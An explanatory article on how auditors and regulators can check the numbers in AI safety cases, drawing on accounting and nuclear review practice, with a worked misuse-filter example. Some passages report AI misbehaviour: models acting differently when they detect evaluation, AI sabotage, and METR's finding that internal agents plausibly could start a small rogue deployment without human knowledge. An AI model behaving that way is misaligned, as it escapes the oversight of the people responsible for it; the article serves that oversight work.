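# Checking the Numbers in AI Safety Cases Without Redoing the Analysis

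## What is an AI safety case, and where do its numbers come from?

A safety case is a document in which the developer of a system sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and AI developers have recently started writing them too. The developer normally prepares the document before a major decision, such as whether to release a system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator then uses the document and the review to decide.

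Many AI safety cases rest on numbers: test results, experts' estimates, and sums and products of both. The regulator or auditor who receives a safety case did not produce these numbers and usually cannot reproduce them, but must judge whether they support the conclusion.

### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The developer sets objectives (for instance, that a risk stays below some threshold), argues that the system meets them, supplies evidence for the argument, and states its scope, the conditions of use under which the argument holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

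The argument consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a chemical weapon". The top-level claim is that the system is safe enough, and the narrower claims below it should together imply it. Evidence is anything people have observed or gathered that bears on a claim, including test scores, usage logs and specialists' opinions.

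An inference step is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several narrow claims to a broader one. Writers of safety cases easily leave it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published AI example that gives no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test shows only how the system performed on that test. To use the score to support a claim about real-world attacks, the writers also have to explain why the test covers the attacks that matter.

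A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or an inference step. A common one in AI is evaluation awareness, which METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, describes as a system detecting that it is in an evaluation. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test. Its good test results are still accurate, but the inference from them to its behaviour elsewhere is now weak.

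### From nuclear power to AI developers

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that their systems were safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to assess safety comprehensively. Safety cases offered an alternative and spread to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research topic, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both brought them into their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. OpenAI followed in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation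 before the continuation of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

Some safety cases have other names. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports, which assess the risks from all its models together and serve the same purpose.

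Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. They add that most practitioners believe in the practice, while critics say it creates false assurance. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to write their safety cases around the decision to deploy, whereas engineers in older industries begin when design begins and maintain the case until they retire the system. This difference affects what kind of numbers a reviewer sees. An aircraft engine's safety case includes test results as one part of a record of the design decisions engineers made to reduce harm. An AI model's safety case has to rely much more on tests of the finished model.

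### Three sources of numbers

Some numbers come from running a test or counting events. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a large example. For eleven months, filters meant to block exchanges about biological weapons had been off on the platforms where outside contractors rated the company's models. Anthropic later used another of its models to check the affected traffic, about 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197, or roughly nine in a million. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic's own staff produced 757 of the flagged exchanges. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which testers deliberately attacked the system. Reviewers read the 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse.

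These are real counts, but they depend on the model that flagged the exchanges. Any dangerous exchange that the model missed is not among the 1,197. Although the count was reassuring, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from very low to low but not negligible, because finding one gap that had gone unnoticed made others more likely.

Other numbers come from people's judgement and are usually called elicited estimates. Developers use them when they lack useful tests. Anthropic's report of February 2026 included a section on the danger that AI might automate research and speed it up beyond control. METR noted that most of the relevant tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic therefore relied on a survey of its own staff. Among other things, it asked them whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had less than a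 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools. METR reviewed that section in May 2026 and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. For the August report, Anthropic consulted 31 specialists in fields that included computer chips, robotics and biotechnology, according to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*.

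An elicited estimate can be good. No test can establish how many people will try to misuse a model next year, so a developer who needs that number has to ask someone to estimate it.

An analyst produces the remaining numbers by adding, multiplying or otherwise combining existing figures. In a footnote to its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic reasons that if sabotage by AI models raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% in relative terms, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and causes harm *H*, its expected harm is *p* × *H*, and raising *p* to 1.5*p* adds 0.5 × *p* × *H*.

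Much of the combining in AI risk reports is done in words. In February Anthropic rated one threat "very low", two "very low but not negligible", and one low "but with substantial uncertainty", then summarized them by saying that risks were low for each of the four. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 does more of this. One of its main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, across most situations) is "very unlikely" to be present unnoticed. Four subclaims support it, each based on a different kind of evidence. The conclusion is "unlikely" in two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. To reach "very unlikely", the analyst has to treat several moderate reasons as reinforcing one another, much as multiplying moderate probabilities gives a small one. Readers can question this step in the same ways they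 would question a multiplication, though it is harder to spot in the text.

### Risk and confidence

A developer may claim that a risk is small, and a reader may be more or less sure that the claim is right. The size of the risk and the reader's confidence in the claim are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as probabilities.

In a sketch of what a safety case might contain, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This threshold concerns how likely the event is. They also want the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim in the argument. Confidence is the probability a person assigns to a claim being true. A reviewer could be 99% confident that the yearly risk is under one in ten million, or only 60% confident. The claimed risk would be the same in both cases, but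 the regulator would be in a different position.

Reviewers of real cases distinguish the risk rating from their confidence in it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but added that several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also disclosed that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks gave METR a better reason to believe the rating, though they didn't make the model safer.

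Confidence in a risk rating can also fall, and a reader who looks only at the rating would miss this. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that in August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### A worked example

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. They are simple enough to check by hand.

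Suppose a company offers an AI model to the public, and a regulator requires the company to show that the model will lead to at most 0.01 expected severe misuse incidents a year. "Expected" means averaged over many years under the same conditions, so the limit is an average of one incident a century. The company uses an input filter to screen requests before they reach the model, and a monitor that checks the requests that get through and stops the misuse attempts it detects. The company's estimate has four inputs.

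| Input | Value | Source | Running result, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misuse | 200 | Experts' estimate | 200 attempts |
| Share that passes the input filter | 1% | Test: 0 of 300 attempts passed; 1% is the 95% upper confidence bound | 2 attempts pass |
| Share of those that the monitor misses | 5% | Separate test: the monitor missed 5 of 100 | 0.1 attempts missed |
| Share of missed attempts that succeed | 1% | Experts' estimate | 0.001 severe incidents |

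The calculation is 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001. The company therefore claims a rate of one severe incident per thousand years, one tenth of the rate the limit allows.

In the test behind the second row, the filter stopped all 300 attempts, but this does not prove that it never fails. The company therefore uses an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test result at a stated level of confidence. A filter that let through 1% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Any higher rate would make that result less likely, so 1% is the bound at the 95% level. The 95% applies only to the filter test, not to the final 0.001.

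This example has all the parts of a safety case. The top claim is that the model will lead to no more than 0.01 expected severe incidents a year. Each row of the table is a narrower claim. The evidence for two of these claims is measurements, and for the other two it is elicited estimates. The inference steps include going from test attempts to real attempts, in the second and third rows, and multiplying the numbers.

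### Why an auditor would not simply repeat the work

To repeat even this small analysis, an auditor would have to devise 300 serious attempts and run them against the filter, devise another 100 for the monitor, and convene experts for the other two inputs. Real cases take more work. Reproducing the count of 1,197 flagged exchanges would mean running a capable model over 133 million exchanges again and then reading what it flagged.

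Reviewers also have little time. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and the August report is 186 pages long. METR published its reviews of two sections of that report on 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. METR didn't spend all of that time working on the reviews, but a reviewer who tried to redo every section from scratch could easily finish after the next report had appeared.

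Secrecy also limits reviewers, who must work with what the developer gives them. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold data, and some of the material is dangerous, such as a collection of prompts that defeat a weapons filter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto its publication but made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, but kept the right to redact non-public information from the published text. Even with this much access, a reviewer can examine an analysis more easily than rerun it.

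Expertise may be the hardest of these to get. Buhl and colleagues list the lack of capacity to review safety cases as one of the main obstacles to using them for frontier AI. Few people can judge whether an attempt to obtain a weapon through a chatbot is realistic, and a developer may already have consulted a large share of them. A second panel from the same small field could then repeat the first panel's opinion without adding much. By contrast, redoing the multiplication in the table takes a minute, and asking the company how its experts arrived at 200 takes one letter.

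## What can an auditor check without redoing the analysis?

Accountants faced this problem long before AI developers did. A bank's accounts include a figure for the loans that customers will never repay. The bank has to estimate this figure because most of those customers have not defaulted yet, and an auditor decides whether the estimate is reasonable. In the United States, auditors of listed companies do this under *AS 2501*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It describes three approaches, which auditors can use alone or together: test how the company reached its estimate, make an independent estimate and compare the two, or look at what has happened since. ISA 540, the international standard, includes the same three.

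Auditors can check numbers with seven separate procedures, listed here roughly from least to most work: reading for consistency, recalculating, tracing a number to its record, repeating a sample, testing the method, comparing with later events, and making an independent estimate. A reviewer of an AI safety case can use all of them.

### Reading and recalculating

Using only the document, a reviewer can check that each number keeps the same value, unit and meaning wherever it occurs. The PCAOB has auditors check that a company uses the same data consistently across its accounts, and that the assumptions behind one estimate agree with those behind the others. The invented company with the misuse filter estimates 200 serious attempts at misuse a year. If it justifies the size of its enforcement team elsewhere in the document by expecting 2,000, a careful reader can find the discrepancy without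 knowing anything about AI. With 2,000 attempts, the calculation gives 0.01 severe incidents a year, the most the limit allows.

An auditor can also compare the document with earlier versions. If a company has changed its method or data source since the previous year, the auditor has to ask why. AI developers who publish a new risk report every few months give reviewers plenty of versions to compare.

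A clean reading rules out contradictions and little else, since the same mistaken 200 could stand on every page.

Recalculation repeats the arithmetic on the developer's own inputs. Here the reviewer multiplies four numbers, gets 0.001, and confirms that 300 attempts without a failure give an upper confidence bound of about 1%. This shows that the stated inputs produce the stated result, but the inputs may still be wrong, and the developer may have been wrong to multiply them. When a developer combines its findings in words, as Anthropic did in August 2026, there is no arithmetic to repeat, and the reviewer can only ask what rule the developer followed.

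### Going to the records

Tracing means following a reported number back to the log, survey form or database it came from. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) do this with the performance figures that power plants submit. A plant reports how many times its safety systems failed to function, and the inspectors compare that total with their own count of the failures the plant reported separately, as the law requires. For emergency power supplies, they check a sample of the recorded hours out of service.

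An auditor can trace the invented company's records from the report to the log to see whether the 300 attempts took place, on what dates, and against which version of the filter, and from the log to the report to see whether the company left any attempts out. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of company data, or the company's controls over both. In safety testing, completeness probably deserves more attention, because leaving out a failure makes the result look better. Suppose one attempt got through the filter and a tester struck it out as invalid. Restoring it raises the upper confidence bound from 1% to about 1.6% and the final estimate from 0.001 to 0.0016. The estimate is still well below the limit, but the reviewer now has a reason to ask what else the testers struck out.

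The records may be wrong even if the numbers match them. For example, a tester could have logged an answer as a refusal when it contained useful instructions.

To find errors of that kind, the reviewer reruns a random sample of the attempts. Rerunning 30 of the 300 takes a tenth of the work of the original test and is a good check for careless record-keeping. If the testers had logged 30 of the 300 outcomes wrongly, the sample would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. If they had logged only three wrongly, it would miss all three about 73% of the time, and three hidden failures would be enough to raise the bound on the filter's failure rate from 1% to about 2.6%. If the sample matches the log, the reviewer can conclude that the testers were broadly honest and competent, but can't confirm a failure rate as low as 1%.

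One mismatch does not prove that the log was wrong, because an AI model can respond differently to the same request and the developer may have replaced the tested version since the test.

### Testing the method

Under AS 2501, auditors who test a company's process for making an estimate evaluate the method, the data and the significant assumptions. They consider the assumptions both individually and in combination. The PCAOB treats an assumption as significant if, for example, small changes in it have a large effect on the estimate, it is open to manipulation or bias, it involves unobservable data, or it depends on the company's intent and ability to do something.

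The invented company's 200 attempts and its 1% success rate both come from experts, so they qualify as significant assumptions. Another significant assumption, that the company will keep the filter and the monitor running all year, isn't in the table. Auditors check such a promise by looking at whether the company has carried out its stated intentions before, what its written plans and budgets show, whether it has the money and the legal freedom to act, and whether any third parties it relies on have committed themselves. A reviewer could ask an AI developer the same questions.

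The reviewer also has to ask where the 300 test attempts came from. If the company's own staff wrote them in a week, the filter's perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker with months to work.

A pass here means that a competent analyst could reasonably have reached this number in this way, though other reasonable methods may give different numbers. When a developer has found that different methods produce significantly different estimates, the auditor has to understand why it chose the one it did. For example, a developer that ran two versions of the filter test and reported the more favorable result would have to explain that choice.

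### Later events and independent estimates

Comparing an estimate with later events takes little work, but the reviewer has to wait for those events. The PCAOB lets auditors use them to the extent that they reflect conditions at the date of the estimate, and warns that the more time passes, the more likely conditions are to have changed. If a customer repays a doubtful loan in February, the auditor learns a good deal about what the loan was worth in December.

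Outcomes provide much less evidence when disasters are rare. If the invented company is right about its rate of 0.001, the chance of a year without a severe incident is 99.9%. If the true rate is 0.1, ten times the limit, the chance is still about 90%, so a first year without a severe incident would hardly help an auditor tell which rate is right.

The intermediate numbers are more useful. According to the company's table, about two misuse attempts a year get past the filter, and the monitor stops nearly all of them. Suppose the monitor stops 40 in the first year. If it misses 5% of the attempts that reach it, about 42 got past the filter and it missed about two. At a 1% success rate, that gives roughly 0.02 severe incidents a year, which is twice the limit, so the claim has failed even though nobody has been harmed. A low count would support the claim less strongly than a high count undermines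 it, because the count leaves out the attempts the monitor misses. The comparison is also less informative if the company released a new model halfway through the year.

An independent estimate usually takes the most work. The PCAOB allows auditors to replace some of the company's methods, data and assumptions with their own and keep the rest, but they must test whatever they keep. Suppose the reviewer convenes new experts, who estimate 50 to 1,000 serious attempts a year, and keeps the company's other three inputs. The result is 0.00025 to 0.005 severe incidents a year, and the whole range is below the limit. This supports the company's estimate of the number of attempts but provides no new information about the filter.

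An auditor who gives a range must include only reasonable outcomes. A range of one to a million attempts would contain almost any figure a company reported, so the auditor could hardly ever disagree. Even if the company's figure falls within a narrow range, the auditor and the company may have made the same mistake.

### How nuclear reviewers sample and grade

The established method most similar to the invented company's table is the probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. This model combines the frequencies of initial faults with the probabilities that equipment and operators fail to respond, to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged. These models are far too large for a regulator to rebuild routinely.

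US regulators rely on peer review instead. A team of outside specialists compares the model with a standard written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the regulator's staff don't need to do their own in-depth review if the peer review was adequate, so they can concentrate on the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. They may still look deeper when a request is unusual or involves novel methods, and they can run confirmatory calculations on selected points.

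Industry guidance describes how to carry out the review. Anderson (2018), of the Nuclear Energy Institute, sent a draft of it to the regulator, which endorsed a later revision. The draft recommends a team of five to eight people for a full review, drawn from other utilities, suppliers and contractors. Nobody may review their own work. The team spends about a working week preparing, beginning with the plant owner's assessment of how far the model meets the standard, and then visits the plant. They check every topic broadly and some in more depth, depending on what they find. During the visit, they may also ask the owner to rerun the model with different inputs.

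AI reviewers could easily copy that last step, because the developer does the computing and the reviewer only chooses the inputs. Nuclear reviewers also walk through the plant to confirm that the model matches what was built. AI reviewers could similarly check that a filter described in the safety case is switched on everywhere. Recalculation would not have revealed that Anthropic's filters had been off on some platforms for eleven months.

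Anderson's draft calls peer review "a sampling process, not an exhaustive quality assurance process". In marginal comments, NRC staff objected to any suggestion that reviewers could skip some of the standard's requirements. The two positions are compatible because many requirements apply dozens of times. For example, a rule about how to model a safety system applies to every system in the plant, and reviewers can judge whether the owner has followed it by checking only some of them.

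An isolated error matters less than a systematic one. Under the NRC's guide, a model still meets a requirement if it does so in most instances and the exceptions are clearly isolated mistakes. It fails if the problem is systematic, for example if the analysts never defined where one component ends and the next begins. In either case, the owner must fix the exceptions or show that they don't matter for the decision. In the invented company's test log, one wrong date would be an isolated mistake. If no entry recorded which version of the filter the testers used, the failure would be systematic, and the reviewer could not tell whether the test applied to the current product.

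The team grades each requirement by "capability category". Category I is the minimum. Category II corresponds to current good practice, and the NRC expects it to be enough for most uses. The team also writes up specific problems, classing the more serious ones as findings and the rest as suggestions. It decides on grades and findings by consensus, though members can record a dissent.

One finding that the NRC presented in 2016 shows how detailed such a review can be. The documents showed that the owner had examined the 100 to 200 most important combinations of failures in the model, but the reviewers found no evidence that anyone had also checked whether a sample of the unimportant ones made physical sense. That check is useful because a fault that produces nonsense in a model's minor results may also affect its major ones.

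A finding is of little use if the owner can dismiss it without addressing it. The NRC has described problems with how owners document their responses: some note only that they disagree with the reviewers, and some do not address how far the issue the reviewers found extends.

This system saves the regulator a lot of work, but it depends on an agreed standard and familiar methods. For newly developed methods, the NRC expects reviewers to examine the supporting material in detail rather than just sample it, and an owner generally can't use such a method in a licensing application while a finding against it remains open. AI developers have no comparable standard, and many of their testing methods are only a few years old. Under nuclear criteria, a typical AI safety case would probably need the detailed examination.

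### Reviewing an argument and building one

METR distinguished between two kinds of outside scrutiny in 2025, after examining a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. In an external review, the developer presents its own evidence and arguments, and the reviewer criticises them. In a holistic assessment, the outside body builds its own case that the risk is high or low. In accounting terms, an external review is like testing the company's process, and a holistic assessment is like making an independent estimate.

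An external reviewer can question the developer as well as read its document. For the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed its employees. One line of questioning helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Checking the document's arithmetic would not have revealed this. But METR had to take many of the answers on trust, and a reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may not think of a danger that the developer has overlooked.

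*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. An external review consists mostly of judging. In the nine US auditing regimes the paper compares, public bodies took on more of all three steps where checking a company's claims took a lot of resources and the potential harm was high. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

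METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is an example of a holistic assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones, and combined the results with the companies' information, published research and the findings of a separate exercise in which testers embedded at Anthropic had probed for weaknesses.

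METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it.

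METR itself chose the question and the structure of the argument, so it did not depend on any developer's list of dangers. Its evidence was less independent. It could test the models directly, but it relied largely on the companies to learn how they used and monitored the models. AS 2501 would require an auditor in that position to test the data the companies supplied. The companies could also withdraw silently from the exercise and redact non-public information about themselves, although they had no right to approve the public report.

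The Frontier Risk Report also differs from an accountant's independent estimate in that it provides no second figure for checking a particular number in one developer's safety case. An accountant estimates the same quantity as the company, so the two figures can be compared. METR instead assessed one danger across four companies and expressed its conclusion in words.

### What each kind of access can settle

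How far down the list of procedures a reviewer can get depends largely on their access. The rows below show the possibilities for the invented company, each adding to the one above it.

| Access | Procedures it allows | What the reviewer can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document alone | Reading for consistency; recalculation; a first look at the method | Whether the four inputs give 0.001; whether 0 passes in 300 attempts supports a bound of 1%; whether the document uses 200 attempts a year throughout | Whether the tests took place and produced the reported results |
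| Logs and data | Tracing; comparison with later events | Whether the logs show 300 attempts with no passes, and 5 misses in 100; whether the company left out any attempts it logged; whether the monitor's catches fit the prediction of two passes a year | Whether testers logged the outcomes correctly; whether the test attempts resemble real ones |
| Staff and models | Repeating a sample; full test of the method; independent estimate | Whether rerun attempts give the same outcomes; whether the tested filter is the one in use; how the experts arrived at 200; whether the reviewer's own attempts get through | How many people will attempt misuse next year; weaknesses that neither side thought to test |

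## How are measured results checked?

A reviewer who has only the document can repeat its multiplication and also check whether the reported test results are possible. The figures in a set of results constrain one another, so some combinations are impossible whatever happened in the tests.

### Figures that cannot all be true

A reader can often check a percentage by recovering the two counts behind it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that found faults in 59.4% of them. It splits that share into 35.5%, 18.8% and 5.1% for different kinds of fault. Out of 138, these are 49, 26 and 7 problems, which add up to 82, or 59.4%, so the figures agree.

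The figures in a paper's abstract sometimes don't match those in its tables. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for running AI tests on secure hardware. According to its abstract, this costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. But its table gives $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) for the secure version and $0.12 for the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 comes from dividing $2.61, the cost on an ordinary processor without the secure features, by $0.12. The error doesn't affect the design, but a regulator who budgeted from the abstract would have less than half the money needed.

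*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a way to check whether a reported average is possible. When people answer in whole numbers, their answers add up to a whole number. Suppose a report says that 28 people rated something from 1 to 7 and gave it a mean of 5.19. The total would have to be 28 × 5.19 = 145.32. The nearest whole numbers are 145, which gives a mean of 5.18, and 146, which gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19.

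The test works for means with two decimal places when the sample is smaller than 100. It works for percentages with one decimal place when the sample is no larger than 1,000, which covers many AI evaluations. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts per benchmark, so every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but their table includes an accuracy of 58.9% and a toxicity rate of 1.7%, neither of which is. The explanation may be innocent, because the paper also gives an accuracy figure that excludes answers the software could not interpret, which changes the denominator. A reviewer would therefore ask for the counts behind the percentages.

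Using the wrong denominator can easily raise a false alarm. The hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has 43 problems, but two are public, and scores normally cover only the other 41. A score of 97.6% is therefore possible, because it is 40 out of 41. A checker who assumed all 43 problems were counted would wrongly reject it, because the nearest possible score would be 42 out of 43, or 97.7%.

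Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 articles from three leading psychology journals. Most had no suitable data or had samples that were too large, which left 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible figure, and 16 had substantial problems. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles, received it or an equivalent confirmation in nine cases, and found reporting errors in all nine. Most of the causes were mundane, such as a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells, or a sample size that still counted excluded participants. In one of the nine, some of the suspect means were correct, because Brown and Heathers had misread how the scale worked.

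GRIM gets weaker as samples grow. With 75 answers, about three quarters of all two-decimal endings are possible, so a random typing error would usually go unnoticed. GRIM also can't check plain counts, such as the invented company's 5 misses in 100. It would suit average ratings from a small panel of experts, or from a staff survey like Anthropic's, if the developer published them.

Readers can check other figures by recalculating them from numbers reported alongside them. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05. Anyone can compute it from the test statistic (a measure of how far the data depart from "no effect") and the degrees of freedom, which reflect the sample size. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology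 (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used statcheck, a program that extracts these numbers from an article, recomputes *p* and flags mismatches. Because a test statistic reported as 2.0 could have been anything from 1.95 to 2.05 before rounding, the program accepts any *p*-value in the corresponding range.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. Of the articles with results, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and 12.9% contained one that changed whether the result was significant. Errors of this second kind affected 1.56% of the results reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as not significant. They could not tell whether the higher rate among significant results came from deliberate rounding, from researchers double-checking only unwelcome results, or from journals preferring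 to publish significant results.

The program statcheck makes mistakes too. In a comparison with an earlier manual check of 49 articles, it detected only 67.5% of the results, because it misses those in tables and unusual formats. It flagged 7.2% of the results it detected, whereas the human checkers had flagged 4.3% of theirs. The rates differed partly because statcheck counts "*p* = .000" as an error and the human checkers did not, and partly because it didn't recognise some legitimate corrections. A flag is therefore a reason to check the result, and a reviewer who treated every flag as an error would wrongly accuse some developers.

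AI safety cases probably contain more failure rates than *p*-values, but the same principle applies. If a developer reports a rate, a sample size and a confidence interval, the reviewer can recompute the interval from the rate and sample size.

### What a perfect score proves

The 1% bound on the invented company's filter is one case of a general formula. If a filter's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of stopping *n* unrelated attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

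(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Unless *n* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A reviewer can use this approximation without a calculator.

| Attempts, all stopped | Exact bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many attempts. To support a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone, the company would need about three million attempts without a failure.

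The company was less careful about its monitor, which missed 5 of 100 attempts in a separate test. It used the observed 5% as the monitor's failure rate, although it had used an upper confidence bound for the filter. If it had used the observed rate for the filter too, it would have entered zero and concluded that severe incidents never happen. By the standard it applied to the filter, the monitor's upper bound is about 10%, since a monitor that missed 10% of attempts would still have about a 6% chance of missing five or fewer in 100. The calculation then becomes 200 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.002 severe incidents a year, which is twice the company's claim but only a fifth of the limit.

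### Error bars and related questions

A benchmark score has error bars for the same reason. For a score *s* on *n* unrelated questions, the standard error is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. A score of 51.4% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so its interval runs from about 47% to 56%. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model in three hardware set-ups and got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. Differences of this size could easily be chance, so they don't show that the hardware affected the model's accuracy.

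Running every question ten times reduces the error from the model's own randomness, but not the error from having only 500 questions. When a developer compares two models on the same questions, a reviewer should ask for the difference in score on each question, because these differences remove the noise from some questions being harder than others.

The formula also assumes that each question provides separate information. Many tests include groups of related questions, such as five about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *r* measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different groups) to 1 (always the same). With 500 questions in groups of five and *r* at 0.5, the test provides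 about as much information as 167 separate questions, and the interval around 51.4% widens from about 4.4 points either way to about 7.6.

Grouping can matter much more for a safety test. Suppose the company's 300 attempts are ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, and the filter always treats rewordings of one idea alike. Then the company has made only ten separate attempts, and the upper confidence bound is 26%. With that value, the calculation gives 0.026 severe incidents a year, more than twice the limit.

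The log would not show this problem. When every attempt fails, the results don't vary, so the reviewer can't estimate *r* from them and has to read the attempts and count the different ideas. In this example, 29 unrelated attempts would be just enough to keep the result under the limit if the filter stopped them all. A small, varied set of attempts could therefore be better evidence than a large, repetitive one.

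### From test attempts to real attackers

Even 300 unrelated attempts support a bound only for similar attempts. Attackers reuse and share methods that work, rather than choosing at random from the testers' list. Suppose someone publishes a method that always defeats the filter, and half of next year's 200 attempts use it. About 100 attempts would then reach the monitor instead of two. Even if the original test contained no mistakes, the calculation would now give about 0.05 severe incidents a year, five times the limit.

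The two rows may also use different definitions of an attempt. The experts may have been thinking of 200 people in the company's first row, while an attempt in the second row is a single request. If each person tries 50 different requests and each request has a 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Then about 79 of the 200 people get past the filter, and if nothing else changes, the result is about 0.04. A reviewer can raise this without seeing any data by asking the company to define "attempt" in each row.

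### Correct arithmetic from faulty tests

All the checks so far depend on successes and failures being recorded correctly. In 2026, several widely used AI benchmarks turned out to have recorded some of them wrongly, although the scores were computed correctly from those records.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model has to fix a fault in the code, and hidden tests then check the fix. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and kept the sound ones. In February 2026, it audited the 138 problems that one of its older models did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers examining each, and found 82 to be faulty. Some of these had tests that depended on details the problem never mentioned. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a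 correct fix that used any other name failed.

OpenAI had selected the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362. But 82 faulty problems are enough to limit what the benchmark can measure. A model that solved all the other problems would score 83.6%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%.

The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested had seen some of the tasks in training, since each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem for those tasks. Memorised answers raise a score, while faulty tests lower it, and the two effects may not cancel out. An unduly low score is often worse for safety, because developers use low scores on dangerous skills as reassurance.

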